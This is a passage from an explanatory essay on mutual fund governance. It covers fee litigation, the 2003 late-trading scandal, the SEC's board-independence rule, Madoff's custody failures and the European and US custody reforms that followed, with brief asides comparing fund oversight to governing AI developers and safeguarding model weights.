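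Advisers also won later trials under section 36(b), including cases against AXA in 2016, Hartford in 2017 and BlackRock in 2019. An adviser can win with a fee well above what a determined negotiator would have accepted, so these results don't show that every fee was fair.

Even if a suit succeeded, the adviser would repay the fund, so the money would benefit whoever owned shares at the time, including people who never paid the disputed fee. *The Flawed Mechanics of Mutual Fund Fee Litigation* (Curtis and Morley, 2015) adds that the law imposes no penalty beyond repayment, which weakens the deterrent.

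### Why boards rarely dismiss an adviser

A fund's board that replaces the adviser usually replaces everyone who runs the fund, whereas an ordinary company's board can dismiss a chief executive and keep the rest of the staff. Phillips adds that investors chose the fund for its manager, and that most independent directors take the job only if they already respect the management.

In the 1990s, the independent directors of the Navellier Series Fund replaced its adviser after a disagreement over the adviser's proposal to merge the fund into another. The adviser sued and campaigned for shareholders' votes. Many investors redeemed their shares, and those who remained rejected the new adviser and brought back the old one. At the Yacktman Fund, independent directors tried to remove the adviser's president, who was also president of the fund, from his post at the fund. The adviser went to court,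 asked shareholders to elect different independent directors, and won.

An independent board would probably find an AI developer even harder to replace than a fund's adviser, because the people who understand a new model best work for the company that trained it. In practice, the board might only be able to restrict the model, stop its use or leave the developer in charge.

### Leaving instead of voting

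John Bogle, founder of the fund company Vanguard, thought the separation of funds from their managers was itself the problem, because it deprived investors of control over the manager and a share of its profits. He predicted in the late 1990s that separately owned management companies would disappear within 25 years, but they are still the norm.

Morley argues that investors benefit from having so little control. They want the risks of a portfolio without those of a management business, and one firm can run dozens of funds more cheaply than each fund could run itself, but not if every fund's investors have a say over the firm. His evidence is Massachusetts Investors Trust, which employed its own managers for decades. The SEC praised it for this in 1966, but three years later it moved its management into a separate company. Morley infers that competition pushed funds toward separation. Separation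 may also have spread because managers set up most funds and keep the management company's profits.

Morley and Curtis explain why investors rarely use their rights to vote and sue. Two funds with identical portfolios might both be priced at $20 a share, while one charges 1 percent a year and the other 0.5 percent. An investor with $10,000 in the expensive fund can redeem at full value, buy the cheaper one and save about $50 a year. The investor could instead campaign or sue to halve the fee, but would save the same $50 and have to pay for the campaign or lawsuit.

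The share price of a badly run manufacturer already reflects the bad management. A shareholder who sells must accept a low price, but a successful campaign for better management raises the value of the shares at once. A mutual fund's share price doesn't include expected future fees, so investors gain nothing immediately by winning a lower fee. According to Morley and Curtis, even large and sophisticated investors will therefore leave the fund or do nothing.

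This also helps explain the Navellier vote. Investors who distrust an adviser can redeem before the ballot, leaving its supporters to decide. Those who stay in a poor fund through inattention can't count on more active investors to improve it. Morley and Curtis would rely less on boards and lawsuits and more on rules like those for consumer products, which apply even if investors do nothing.

However, Phillips points out that investors may owe sales charges, redemption fees or capital gains tax when they switch funds, and he calls redemption an incomplete protection.

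### Bargaining without firing

Defenders of fund boards reply that dismissals are a poor measure of a board's work. Directors can press an adviser to hire a new portfolio manager, spend more on research, or close a fund to new investors before it grows too large. They can also negotiate a temporary fee waiver, a permanent cut, or breakpoints, which are lower rates on assets above a certain amount, as in the Oakmark schedule. Phillips says directors sometimes veto an adviser's plans before anyone outside hears of them.

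Outsiders can't easily check this kind of private bargaining. Phillips cites a 2000 SEC staff study in which a $1 billion fund's yearly operating expenses, as a share of assets, were 0.66 percentage points lower than a similar $1 million fund's. Boards may have won some of that saving for investors, but competition could also have lowered fees, and a large fund spreads fixed costs such as its audit over more money. The directors' bargaining power also depends on the adviser believing that they might refuse to renew its contract, and the Navellier and Yacktman cases gave advisers reason to doubt that they would.

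Phillips also notes that in fiscal year 2002 the SEC brought 163 cases over false financial statements against companies other than funds, and only two cases of any kind involving registered funds or their advisers. He credits independent directors with part of that difference. But a low number of cases can also mean that regulators missed misconduct, and a trading scandal at several large fund companies broke the month after his paper appeared.

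## The 2003 trading scandal and the 75 percent rule

On September 3, 2003, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, announced that several mutual fund companies had let a hedge fund (a private investment pool, usually for wealthy people and institutions) profit at the expense of their own investors. Investment Executive's *New York investigation reveals mutual fund fraud* reported that Spitzer compared the companies to a casino that bans loaded dice but lets favoured gamblers use them for a share of the winnings. About half of US households owned mutual funds, which held more than $6 trillion, according to Mahoney's *Manager-Investor Conflicts in Mutual Funds*.

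*Do independent directors and chairmen matter* (Ferris and Yan, 2007) covers 448 fund families, each a group of funds run by one adviser. Regulators charged 28 of them. Independent directors held an average of 77 percent of the board seats in those 28 families. The SEC still responded to the scandal by trying to make fund boards more independent, and economists began to test whether that would help.

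### Buying at an old price

Late trading means ordering a fund's shares after the fund has set the day's price, usually at 4 p.m. New York time, and still getting that price instead of the next day's. If a large company announces unexpectedly good results at 5 p.m., a late trader can buy into a fund that owns the company's stock before the fund's price reflects the news. The SEC's pricing rule forbids late trading.

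Market timing covers rapid trading in and out of a fund, and trading on out-of-date prices even when the order arrives on time. The Tokyo stock exchange closes in the middle of the New York night, so a US fund that values its Japanese shares at their last closing prices is using prices more than 12 hours old by 4 p.m. If US shares have risen sharply during the day, Japanese shares will probably rise when Tokyo reopens, and a trader can buy into the fund before its price catches up. Market timing is not illegal in itself, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Banc of America Capital Management, LLC* explains, but an adviser breaches its duty to investors if it secretly lets a favoured client do it for the adviser's own gain.

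Both practices take money from a fund's other investors in the same way. Suppose a fund has 10 million shares and values its investments at $100 million, so each share costs $10.00. The investments are now worth $102 million, or $10.20 a share, because of news the fund has not yet taken into account. A trader buys 1 million shares for $10 million, which the fund keeps as cash.

The next day the fund updates its values. It now has $112 million and 11 million shares, so each share is worth about $10.18. The trader sells for about $10,182,000, a gain of $182,000. The other investors still have 10 million shares, but each is worth $10.18 instead of $10.20, so together they have lost the same $182,000. The trader owned one eleventh of the fund, and so took one eleventh of a $2 million gain that belonged to the existing investors.

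An investor with $10,000 in this fund would lose about $18, too little to notice among ordinary price changes. A trader who repeats the trade every week will sometimes lose money but will profit on average. Zitzewitz (2003) calculated in *Who Cares About Shareholders* that such trading could earn 35 to 70 percent a year in international funds, and 10 to 25 percent in funds that held small companies' shares or certain kinds of bonds. He estimated that long-term investors in international funds lost 0.56 percent of their money a year to these trades in 1998 and 1999, and 1.14 percent in 2001.

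Ferris and Yan put the assets of international stock funds at $190 billion in 2002. At the 2001 rate of loss, investors in those funds would have lost about $2.2 billion a year. This rough estimate includes losses from trades that no fund manager had agreed to and excludes losses in other kinds of funds. By 2005, fund companies had paid more than $3.1 billion in fines and restitution.

### Canary Capital and Bank of America

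The hedge fund in Spitzer's case was Canary Capital Partners, run by Edward Stern. Stern started trading with private money in 1998 and began accepting outside investors in September 2000, according to ThinkAdvisor (2003). Canary returned 49.5 percent after fees in 2000.

In April 2001 Stern met Theodore Sihpol, a broker at Bank of America who had called him looking for business. Stern described how Canary timed mutual funds and asked whether it could time the bank's own fund family, Nations Funds. Sihpol took the request to the co-president of the funds' adviser, which the bank also owned. In return for permission, Canary would place an equal amount of long-term money, which the industry called "sticky assets", in other Nations Funds. Sihpol also hoped to take over management of the Stern family's fortune from a competitor.

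The adviser's chief administrative officer objected that the company was turning other market timers away. The co-president overruled him and called the managers of three of the four funds that Canary wanted to trade. Each call lasted a few minutes. The managers agreed to let Canary trade up to 1 percent of a fund's assets and make about one round trip a week. According to the SEC, nobody analysed what the trading would cost the funds' other investors.

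Canary started with $16.8 million across the four funds and planned to nearly double its trading capital with money borrowed from the bank. The bank gave Canary access to an electronic system that accepted orders until 7 p.m. Between May 2001 and January 2003, Canary asked eight times for access to more funds or higher limits. In the same period, the adviser was telling brokers that Nations Funds allowed no more than eight exchanges per account each year.

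Employees whom the adviser called the "timing police" looked for suspicious trades. They twice blocked trades by another client, TranSierra Capital, but the adviser lifted the block both times when they learned that a portfolio manager had approved the trades. TranSierra made 524 trades and almost $2 million in profit before a new portfolio manager complained in June 2003 that the trading hurt his fund's performance.

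An adviser earns fees on sticky assets, but the other investors in the fund being traded bear the cost of the trading. Suppose the trader in the earlier example also leaves $10 million for a year in another fund, where the adviser charges 0.5 percent. The adviser earns $50,000 from the deposit, but a single successful trade costs the investors in the first fund $182,000.

Canary agreed to pay $30 million in restitution and a $10 million penalty, CBS News reported. Spitzer alleged in his complaint that Canary had made similar arrangements with funds run by Janus, Strong and Bank One. In March 2004 Bank of America agreed to pay $375 million, made up of $250 million in improper gains and a $125 million penalty, according to the SEC (2004). The payment was part of a $675 million settlement with Bank of America and FleetBoston, which were about to merge. The settlement also included $160 million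 in lower fees for investors. Bank of America neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

FleetBoston owned the Columbia funds. Executives at the company that sold those funds had made timing agreements with at least nine investors, including Canary, according to the complaints described in ThinkAdvisor's *Spitzer, SEC Set Sights on FleetBoston's Columbia* (2004).

### What the custodian and the directors could see

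Nobody had to remove a security from custody to make these trades. In the $100 million example, the custodian receives the trader's $10 million and pays out $10,182,000 the next day on a proper instruction. The extra $182,000 comes from the fund's other cash or from selling investments. The custodian's records agree with the fund's at every step, and an accountant who arrived unannounced would find every security in place.

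At the correct price of $10.20, the trader's $10 million would have bought about 980,000 shares instead of 1 million. The transfer agent records how many shares each investor receives, and the custodian has no reason to question the number. A custodian of model weights would be just as unlikely to notice if a developer gave a customer access that the developer's published policy prohibited.

The directors of Nations Funds knew more than the custodian could have. According to the SEC, in 2002 they approved a fee on short-term trades in funds that were vulnerable to timing. At the same meeting or as part of the same decision, they exempted one of the timing clients from the fee. The funds' investors did not learn of the exemption or the arrangement behind it. PBS (2004) reported Spitzer as saying that the directors had acknowledged the problem and then let a favoured client continue.

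A board overseeing an AI model could make the same mistake by restricting a dangerous capability for the public and then exempting a large customer. Requiring the board to publish its exemptions would make the mistake harder to hide.

Late trading would have been harder for the directors to discover because it went through the bank's brokerage. One trustee argued that a board could not have known what a broker in New York was doing. "If somebody is doing something wrong, they're not going to tell you," he said in *Nations Funds Trustees Defend Oversight of Assets*. Each trustee oversaw more than 80 funds. Directors also depended on information from executives who might have had something to hide. The vice chairman of Fred Alger, another fund company, pleaded guilty to tampering with evidence in the investigation, the SEC (2003) announced.

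The settlement required Bank of America to use its "best efforts" to persuade eight of the ten Nations Funds directors to leave by May 2005. The directors disputed this term, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Nations Directors Will Not Go Quietly Into the Night*. An adviser has no direct legal power to remove independent directors, although it can press them to resign. This limit protects directors who challenge an adviser, but also makes it hard to replace directors who have failed to do so.

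### The compliance officer and the 75 percent rule

The SEC believed that some boards had lacked information and others had failed to ask hard questions, and it adopted a reform for each problem. In December 2003 it required every fund to appoint a chief compliance officer who would bring relevant information to the board. Bank of America went further at Nations Funds, promising a full-time senior officer who would report only to the board and review advisory fees as well as compliance.

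In 2004 the SEC tried to help directors act on that information. It voted three to two that a fund using any of ten common exemptions from the Investment Company Act must have an independent chair and a board with at least 75 percent independent directors. Since 2001, such funds had needed only a simple majority of independent directors. The three commissioners in favor reasoned that an independent chair would control the agenda and bargain harder with the adviser. The two dissenters thought that existing rules were adequate and that the other commissioners had not seriously considered the cost.

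The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the rule in court. It argued that Congress had set the requirement at 40 percent and that none of the abuses in the scandal had involved the ten exemptions. Chief Judge Ginsburg (2005), in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC*, rejected both arguments. The court reasoned that 40 percent was a minimum, and that the SEC could act before anyone abused the exemptions because a board that had missed one conflict of interest might miss others. But it held that the SEC had failed to consider properly what the rule would cost funds. The SEC had also failed to consider making each fund disclose whether it had an independent chair, instead of requiring one.

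About a week later, the SEC approved the rule again by the same three-to-two vote, just before its chairman, William Donaldson, left office. The SEC wrote in its release that the rule needed "no modification". The Chamber sued again. In April 2006 the court ruled that the SEC had not given the public a chance to comment, and allowed the agency 90 days to reconsider, according to the Chamber's *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*. The SEC reopened the question and published its economists' research in December, but the 75 percent rule never took effect.

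By then, 80 percent of the 147 fund groups with a single board in an industry survey already met the 75 percent standard for independent directors, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Investment Company Governance* (2007). The institute opposed the rule and preferred a two-thirds requirement, which 93 percent of those groups met. It also argued that the cost would fall most heavily on small advisers, whose founders often chair the funds they set up.

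### Were independent boards less likely to be in the scandal?

Ferris and Yan collected board data from fund documents filed in 2002, before the scandal could have changed the boards. The 448 families in their study managed about 97 percent of the industry's assets.

| | All 448 families | 28 charged families |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of independent directors | 70% | 77% |
| Boards with an independent chair | 13% | 10% |
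| Funds overseen by each independent director | 19 | 62 |
| Average pay of an independent director | $32,650 | $115,186 |
| Boards with a pricing committee | 27% | 17% |

The charged families had a higher share of independent directors, but they were also larger, and large families tended to have more independent boards. When Ferris and Yan used a statistical model to control for size and other board characteristics, they detected no relationship between the share of independent directors and the odds of being charged. Those odds were about a third as high for families with an independent chair as for those without one, but with only 28 charged families, a difference of that size could easily have been chance.

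Other features of boards were more clearly related to the scandal. Families whose directors oversaw many funds were more likely to face charges, as were families that paid their directors more than the workload seemed to explain. A family's odds of facing charges were less than a fifth as high if it had a pricing committee, which sets policy on how the fund values its shares. This is plausible, since late trading and timing both exploit a fund's price. However, none of these relationships was statistically significant in a smaller comparison of 124 families.

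Regulators' charges are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, because regulators may have looked first at large companies, where a case would protect more investors. *Who Cares About Shareholders* instead measures how quickly and effectively funds protected their investors from timing. Zitzewitz found that funds with more insiders on their boards did less to protect them. According to Spatt's (2006) *Literature Review on Independent Mutual Fund Chairs and Directors*, which the SEC's economists published while the 75 percent rule was under reconsideration, Zitzewitz also found that more independent boards tended to set higher fees on short-term trades. But a board like that of Nations Funds could look protective if judged by such fees, even though it exempted a market timer from the one it had adopted.

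Pressure from investors may have helped too. Ferris and Yan describe a 2006 study by Meijun Qian, who found fewer trading violations at funds whose investors moved their money more readily in response to returns. This supports Morley's argument that the right to redeem disciplines fund managers, although the scandal shows that it did not always do so in time.

### Fees and returns

Peter Tufano and Matthew Sevick produced the earliest well-known evidence in favour of independent boards. They examined boards at the 50 largest fund sponsors in 1992 and found that fees were lower where boards were smaller and had a higher proportion of independent directors. They also found that better-paid independent directors approved higher fees.

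The finding on independence depends on whether researchers count funds or fund families. Funds in one family usually share a board, so treating 100 funds with the same directors as 100 separate observations makes a result look more certain than it is. When Tufano and Sevick treated each family as a single observation, the link between independence and fees was no longer statistically significant.

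Ferris and Yan used four methods to estimate the relationship between board independence and fund fees in 2002. In three of the four, funds whose boards were more independent charged slightly higher fees, and only the method that treated every fund as separate gave a significant result. Board size was more consistently related to fees. Funds with five more directors had yearly expenses 9 to 11 basis points (0.09 to 0.11 percentage points) higher, compared with a median of 102 basis points. They found no relationship between board independence and returns.

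Spatt reports that Felix Meschke, who followed funds from 1995 to 2004, found that funds with independent chairs charged lower fees and that funds lowered their fees after switching to an independent chair. The Investment Company Institute describes the difference in total expenses as slight. The change after a switch is better evidence of the chair's effect than a comparison between funds, because much else about a fund company stays the same when it changes its chair. However, a company might make both changes for another reason, such as to win back investors.

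Meschke's results for the rest of the board were less consistent. A higher share of independent directors was associated with higher fees from 1995 to 2001 and lower fees from 2002 to 2004. He found no sign that independent chairs or boards improved returns, and funds with more independent boards generally returned less.

For the SEC's debate, Fidelity, a large fund company, commissioned a study from Geoffrey Bobroff and Thomas Mack. They found that funds with management chairs had better performance rankings over three, five and ten years. But they classified each fund by its current chair and then looked back at its record. SEC staff found that only 3 of the 14 fund families with independent chairs had had them for the full ten years, so much of the independent group's record came from years when a management chair was in charge.

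Independent boards do seem to make some decisions differently. Spatt cites research by Bill Ding and Russ Wermers, who found that poorly performing portfolio managers were more likely to be replaced at funds whose boards had more independent directors. Ajay Khorana, Tufano and Lei Wedge found that independent boards were quicker to merge a poorly performing fund into another, but the effect was significant only where at least 90 percent of directors were independent. The Investment Company Institute objects that these were mainly mergers between fund families, which often happen after one adviser takes over another, so the new parent company may have made the decision.

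### Why the results conflict

Most fund boards in 2002 had too similar a share of independent directors for a comparison to show much. The median fund's board was 76 percent independent, and three-quarters of funds had boards that were at least 68 percent independent. A study of these boards can compare 68 percent with 83 percent, but it cannot show the effect of going from no independent directors to a majority, which is the more relevant comparison for an AI developer with no independent board.

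Differences in returns are also hard to detect because luck affects them so much. The SEC's economists illustrated this by assuming that returns vary by 12 percentage points from fund to fund each year. Suppose a researcher takes the fund families in Ferris and Yan's data and compares one year's returns for the 62 that had independent chairs and the 386 that didn't. If 12 points is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 12 × √(1/62 + 1/386), or about 1.6 points. Chance alone would then often produce a difference larger than a real advantage of 1 point a year, which would be worth $100 a year to someone with $10,000 invested.

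The institute replied that if an independent chair could add even 1 percent a year to returns, investors would have noticed and more funds would have appointed one. It also pointed out that fees vary less than returns, so Ferris and Yan should have been able to detect a substantial effect on fees. But their estimates are less precise than the institute suggested. When they counted each fund family once, an independent chair was associated with fees 3 basis points lower, with a margin of error from about 14 basis points lower to 8 higher. That range includes a slight reduction like the one Meschke found, so the two studies do not necessarily contradict each other.

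Causation can also run the other way. If companies with serious conflicts of interest appoint more independent directors to deal with them, a comparison across funds could link independent boards to high fees even if those directors had lowered the fees. Spatt adds that if every fund chose the board that suited it best, researchers would find no overall relationship between independence and results. Requiring all funds to have the same proportion of independent directors could then leave some of them worse off.

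How a fund is sold can also distort the comparison. Many funds with independent chairs belonged to banks, which often sold them through brokers and charged investors for the brokers' work. A study that doesn't adjust for this may wrongly attribute these charges to the independent chair. Meschke adjusted for it, but Ferris and Yan did not.

Spatt concluded that boards that were more independent were more likely to make certain decisions in investors' favour, but that broad comparisons gave little consistent evidence that their funds had lower fees or higher returns. The evidence gives some support for having independent directors, but much less for requiring any particular percentage of them.

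### Directors with their own money in the fund

Independence removes some of a director's reasons to favour the adviser, but it doesn't give the director a financial reason to work hard for investors, as owning shares in the fund might. Cremers, Driessen and colleagues (2008), in *Does Skin in the Game Matter*, collected data on directors' holdings in the largest families of stock funds. Funds whose independent directors had invested little or nothing in them returned about 2 percentage points a year less than their risk would predict. In families where independent directors owned little across all the funds, the shortfall was about 2.5 points. Higher fees explained only a small part of the shortfall.

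Directors might simply avoid funds that they know are badly run. Cremers and colleagues tested this with a model in which each director invests in half of the funds. If directors choose with inside knowledge, the funds each director picks should do better than the ones that director avoids. But if they choose at random, and a fund does well as long as at least one director has a reason to watch it, then most of the funds that one director avoids will also do well because another director has invested in them.

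With *d* directors, the performance gap between the funds a director holds and those the director avoids is (1/2)^(*d*−1) times the gap between well-watched and neglected funds. If neglected funds lag by 2 points a year and there are five directors, one director's choices would beat the rest by only 0.125 points (2 × 1/16). If the directors had inside knowledge, the gap would be the full 2 points. Cremers and colleagues found no evidence that directors' choices outperformed the funds they avoided, which fits the idea that ownership makes directors more watchful. They caution that their results show an association but do not prove causation.

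*Directors' Ownership in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, 2006) found only a weak relationship between directors' holdings and later returns in more than 2,400 funds. About two-thirds of directors owned shares in the funds they oversaw, with an average of $14,000 in each fund and $267,000 in total. They tended to own more where supervision seemed most valuable, such as in funds with riskier investments. Some evidence also suggested that directors bought into funds that had already done well, so good returns may lead to ownership as well as result from it.

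Directors' investments in their own funds did not keep those funds out of the trading scandal. In the fund families that regulators charged, 60 percent of independent directors had more than $100,000 in the funds, compared with 31 percent across all families. The charged families' larger size may explain part of the difference, since their directors earned more and had more funds to choose from.

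This remedy would be difficult to copy for an AI developer. A director who owns shares in a mutual fund has the same interest as the investors the board protects, while owning shares in an AI developer would give the director an interest in the company the board is supposed to restrain.

More recently, Haghbaali (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Intense Monitors on Mutual Fund Boards*, considers the earlier evidence on fund boards inconclusive and suggests that researchers paid too little attention to who the directors were. He identified fund directors who had also served on the boards of ordinary companies and had experience of close supervision there, such as three years on an audit committee or the forced departure of a chief executive.

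Funds with such directors were more likely to replace a portfolio manager after poor results. They also showed some signs of less window dressing, the practice of buying recently successful stocks just before a fund publishes its holdings. But their boards put too much weight on recent results, and these funds improved less after a change of manager than other funds did. Funds were also more likely to appoint such directors after a scandal. A researcher who compared boards only after a scandal could therefore find the most experienced directors at the funds with the worst records and wrongly conclude that those directors had made things worse.

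## When custodians failed: Madoff's feeder funds and State Street

During the trading scandal of 2003, the funds' securities stayed safely in custody. Bernard Madoff's clients were worse off, because the securities on their statements did not exist. Madoff, a New York broker and former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The $65 billion usually given as the size of the fraud includes profits he invented.

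### One firm did every job

Madoff's business was not a registered fund, so the Investment Company Act's rules on custody and directors did not apply to it. His brokerage firm managed clients' accounts, chose the investments, said it had carried out the trades, acted as custodian of the shares and wrote the statements. His clients therefore had only the records he produced. A mutual fund's custodian keeps separate records, so if the adviser invents a purchase, those records will not show it and someone may question the discrepancy.

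Much of the money Madoff managed came from feeder funds, which collect money from investors and pass it to another manager. Madoff said he invested it in shares of large US companies and limited the risk with options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. He reported remarkably steady returns. The SEC received six substantial complaints about him between 1992 and 2008, according to its inspector general's *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). The SEC responded with two investigations and three examinations but never verified his trading with an independent party.

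### The check nobody made

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes a check that the SEC's examiners had not made. Consultants later compared the holdings Madoff reported to Fairfield, one of the feeder funds, with the records of the Depository Trust Company, the central depository, for 14 stocks on January 26, 2005. The documents Madoff had sent to Fairfield implied that he was holding 35,682,300 shares in those companies for it. The depository had 90,200 in his firm's account.

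One client's paperwork showed almost 400 times the 90,200 shares that the whole firm had at the depository. Even those 90,200 probably belonged to a different part of the firm, which traded shares with other brokers.

The consultants found a similar gap in the trading records. Statements for two Kingate funds showed trades in 1,643,600 shares of the software company Oracle on March 14, 2005. Madoff's firm had reported to Nasdaq that it traded only about 136,850 Oracle shares that day, for all its customers and its own account combined.

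The SEC came close to finding this out several times:

| When | What SEC staff did | What they left undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Got the depository's records from Madoff | Asking the depository for them |
| 2003–04 | Drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data | Sending the letter |
| 2005 | Asked Barclays, which Madoff said cleared his trades in London, and learned that his account had no recent transactions | Asking the Barclays affiliate that the bank's reply had named |
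| 2006 | Got Madoff's account number at the depository | Checking the account |

Madoff expected the last of these to expose him. "I thought it was the end, game over," he told the inspector general's office, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

A call to the depository would not by itself have settled whether the shares existed. Madoff told examiners that he traded in Europe before the US markets opened, so a foreign custodian could in theory have held the missing shares. The examiners would have had to rule that out, but few people traded US shares in Europe at those hours, and the shortfall was far too large to ignore.

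Investors could not have repeated all of the consultants' analysis, because the feeder funds and their auditors had no access to the trading records it used, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General. Some private firms still concluded from public information that Madoff's account of his trading made no sense, and declined to invest. Others took comfort from the SEC's examinations, although the examiners had never addressed the important question. Madoff mentioned the examinations to people who hesitated, which made the fraud easier to sell.

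An inspector of an AI developer could repeat the 1992 mistake by relying on access logs that the developer selected and handed over. The inspector would need to get the logs directly from whoever runs the storage.

### Luxalpha's custodian

Some of Madoff's investors had a large bank as custodian and lost their money anyway. Luxalpha was a Luxembourg fund regulated under the European rules for funds sold to the public. The Swiss bank UBS served as its manager, custodian and administrator, and four of the fund's six directors worked for UBS, according to The Financial Express' *UBS seeks to deny duty over Madoff funds*.

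The European rules made a custodian responsible for safekeeping a fund's assets. But Luxalpha's subscription form stated that UBS "is not the safekeeping agent of the assets of the fund", because a US broker-dealer (Madoff's firm) had them.

Irving Picard, the trustee who recovers money for Madoff's customers, sued UBS for $2 billion. He alleged that UBS had found signs of fraud and still made Madoff the sub-custodian (a firm that holds assets for the main custodian), according to PR Newswire's *Trustee for Liquidation of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Seeks $2 Billion*. In a complaint about a sister fund of Luxalpha, Picard quotes a UBS employee telling a colleague to accept Luxalpha as a client because "we cannot permit ourselves to lose $300 million". He also alleges there that UBS delegated its duties because Madoff demanded it, and protected itself with insurance and with promises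 from others to cover its losses. In his Luxalpha complaint, he calls those promises secret.

These are a plaintiff's allegations. UBS said that it had set up such funds at its clients' request.

Under this arrangement, an investor's money went to Luxalpha's account at UBS and then to Madoff's firm. Madoff reported that he had bought shares with it. As custodian, UBS could record those shares in its books, and as administrator, it could use them to calculate the fund's value. Comparing UBS's records with Madoff's would have revealed no discrepancy, because UBS's records were based on what Madoff reported. An investor who read that Luxalpha had a separate manager, custodian and administrator would have seen three safeguards, but all three depended on Madoff's reports.

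A developer could do the same with model weights. Suppose it appoints a bank as custodian, but the bank has no data centre suitable for running a large model, so it hires the developer's own cloud division to store the files. The developer's engineers would still control the machines, even though the contract names an outside custodian. The rules for an AI custodian would have to cover every subcontractor, down to whoever can copy the files.

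### The losses and the lawsuits

Luxalpha had $1.4 billion in net assets on November 17, 2008. Business Standard's *UBS must transfer Madoff-linked funds to liquidator* reports that the fund had about €38.8 million the following year. That was roughly 4 percent of the earlier amount. A Luxembourg judge ordered UBS to move the remaining money to another bank within 24 hours or pay €1 million a day. Swissinfo puts the combined losses of Luxalpha and a similar fund, LuxInvest, at about $1.7 billion.

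Luxalpha's investors first had to establish whether they could sue its custodian, UBS, directly. The fund held the contract with UBS, so the right to recover lost assets arguably belonged to the fund. A test case in early 2010 was to decide the question, according to The Financial Express' *Madoff case to test Luxembourg fund rules*. The court ruled for UBS, and a lawyer for some of the investors said he would appeal. Luxalpha's liquidators had already filed their own suit against UBS and others.

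The Luxembourg law firm Arendt (2014) describes a later case in which a company that managed an investment fund sued the custodian, the management companies, the auditor and Luxalpha's former directors. The company sought compensation for its worthless shares, as well as the fees it had paid to keep them in custody.

HSBC faced similar claims. Its Luxembourg unit was custodian for Herald Fund, which sued in 2009 for either the return of securities and cash worth $2.5 billion or $5.6 billion in damages, plus interest in both cases, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Herald accused the bank of failing in its custodian's duty to protect the fund from the fraud, Claims Journal (2025) reports. On October 24, 2025, Luxembourg's highest court rejected HSBC's appeal over the securities but accepted its appeal over the cash. HSBC's *Update on Herald Fund SPC litigation relating to the Madoff fraud* (2025)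 announced a $1.1 billion provision and a second appeal, and warned that the final cost could be very different.

SIPC (2025), the body that protects customers of failed US brokers, reports that in June 2025 Picard also announced a settlement with the liquidators of Luxembourg Investment Fund, another fund that had invested with Madoff through UBS. The settlement came more than 16 years after Madoff's confession. Investors who chose a European fund because its custodian was a well-known bank might reasonably have expected to learn sooner what the bank owed.

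### Europe made the custodian pay

The old European rules required a custodian to pay for losses caused by an "unjustifiable failure" to perform its duties. National courts could disagree about what that meant, especially if the custodian had chosen a sub-custodian with reasonable care. The European Union replaced this standard with near-automatic liability, first for hedge funds and other alternative funds under a 2011 directive, and then for ordinary public funds under a 2014 directive that took effect in March 2016.

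A custodian must now promptly replace any security that it or its sub-custodian loses, either with an identical one or with its value in money. It is exempt only if it proves that the loss came from an external event beyond its reasonable control, whose consequences it could not have avoided despite every reasonable effort. The detailed rules also treat a security as lost if the fund's supposed ownership of it turns out never to have existed, which covers fictitious shares like Madoff's.

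For public funds, a contract cannot remove or limit this liability, so a disclaimer like the one on Luxalpha's subscription form would be void. Managers of alternative funds can agree to shift the liability to a sub-custodian under certain conditions. But the 2011 directive bars them from delegating investment decisions to the custodian or its sub-custodian, so Madoff could not have both chosen the investments and held the assets. Strict liability covers only securities that a custodian can hold. For other assets, such as a stake in a private company, the custodian mainly has to verify ownership and keep a record.

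This liability gives a bank a strong reason to refuse a client like Madoff. If a bank charged 0.02 percent a year to look after a $1.4 billion fund, it would earn $280,000 a year, and replacing the whole portfolio would take 5,000 years of fees. The bank will want to know where the shares are, and will charge more or decline the business if it can't find out.

The remedy suits shares because an identical share fully compensates the fund. It would do little after a theft of model weights, because the developer would still have its own copy and the custodian would have nothing to return. The people most at risk would not be parties to the contract. Lawmakers would have to set a sum in advance or let courts assess the harm, which could exceed what a custodian could pay or insure.

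### The United States sent in accountants

In December 2009 the SEC tightened its custody rule for investment advisers, which protects clients other than the registered funds covered by section 17(f). An adviser with custody of clients' assets already had to keep them with a "qualified custodian", generally a bank or brokerage firm, but until then it did not need a surprise examination if the custodian sent statements straight to the clients. A firm that was both adviser and broker could therefore act as its own custodian, send the statements itself and avoid the examination. Madoff's firm was a broker that had also registered as an adviser in 2006.

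The amended rule requires most advisers with custody to have a surprise examination by an independent accountant every year. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day. Advisers that have custody only because they can deduct their fees from clients' accounts are exempt from the examination, and private funds can generally send their investors audited accounts instead.

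An adviser that holds the assets itself, or leaves them with an affiliate, must also obtain a yearly report on the custodian's internal controls. The accountant who writes the report must be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, and subject to its inspections. This requirement addresses another failure in the Madoff case, where SEC examiners did not look into two complaints that his auditor lacked independence.

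As part of the report, the accountant must reconcile clients' assets with the records of a custodian unconnected to the adviser. For US shares held by a brokerage firm, this custodian is usually the depository. The SEC failed to make this comparison in 1992, 2004 and 2006, and now requires it every year.

The SEC still allowed advisers to keep clients' assets with an affiliate. The American rule makes hidden losses easier to discover, while the European rule determines who pays for them. Discovery probably matters more for model weights, because payment cannot recover a stolen copy. An early warning might at least let potential victims prepare, though an accountant's count would not provide one.

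### State Street's invoices

A custodian can keep every share safe and still overcharge its clients. State Street, a Boston bank, is one of the largest custodians of US funds. The SEC (2019) announced that the bank agreed in June 2019 to pay over $88 million to settle charges that it had overcharged mutual funds and other registered funds.

The funds had agreed to reimburse State Street for certain expenses of looking after their assets, including messages on SWIFT, a secure network that banks use to send each other instructions. State Street added a hidden markup to the cost of these messages. According to NYU Law's record of the SEC order, the overcharging lasted from 1998 into 2015. It came to $170 million across thirteen types of expense, including over $110 million for SWIFT messages, according to Financial Planning's *State Street to pay $89M to SEC for overcharging clients*.

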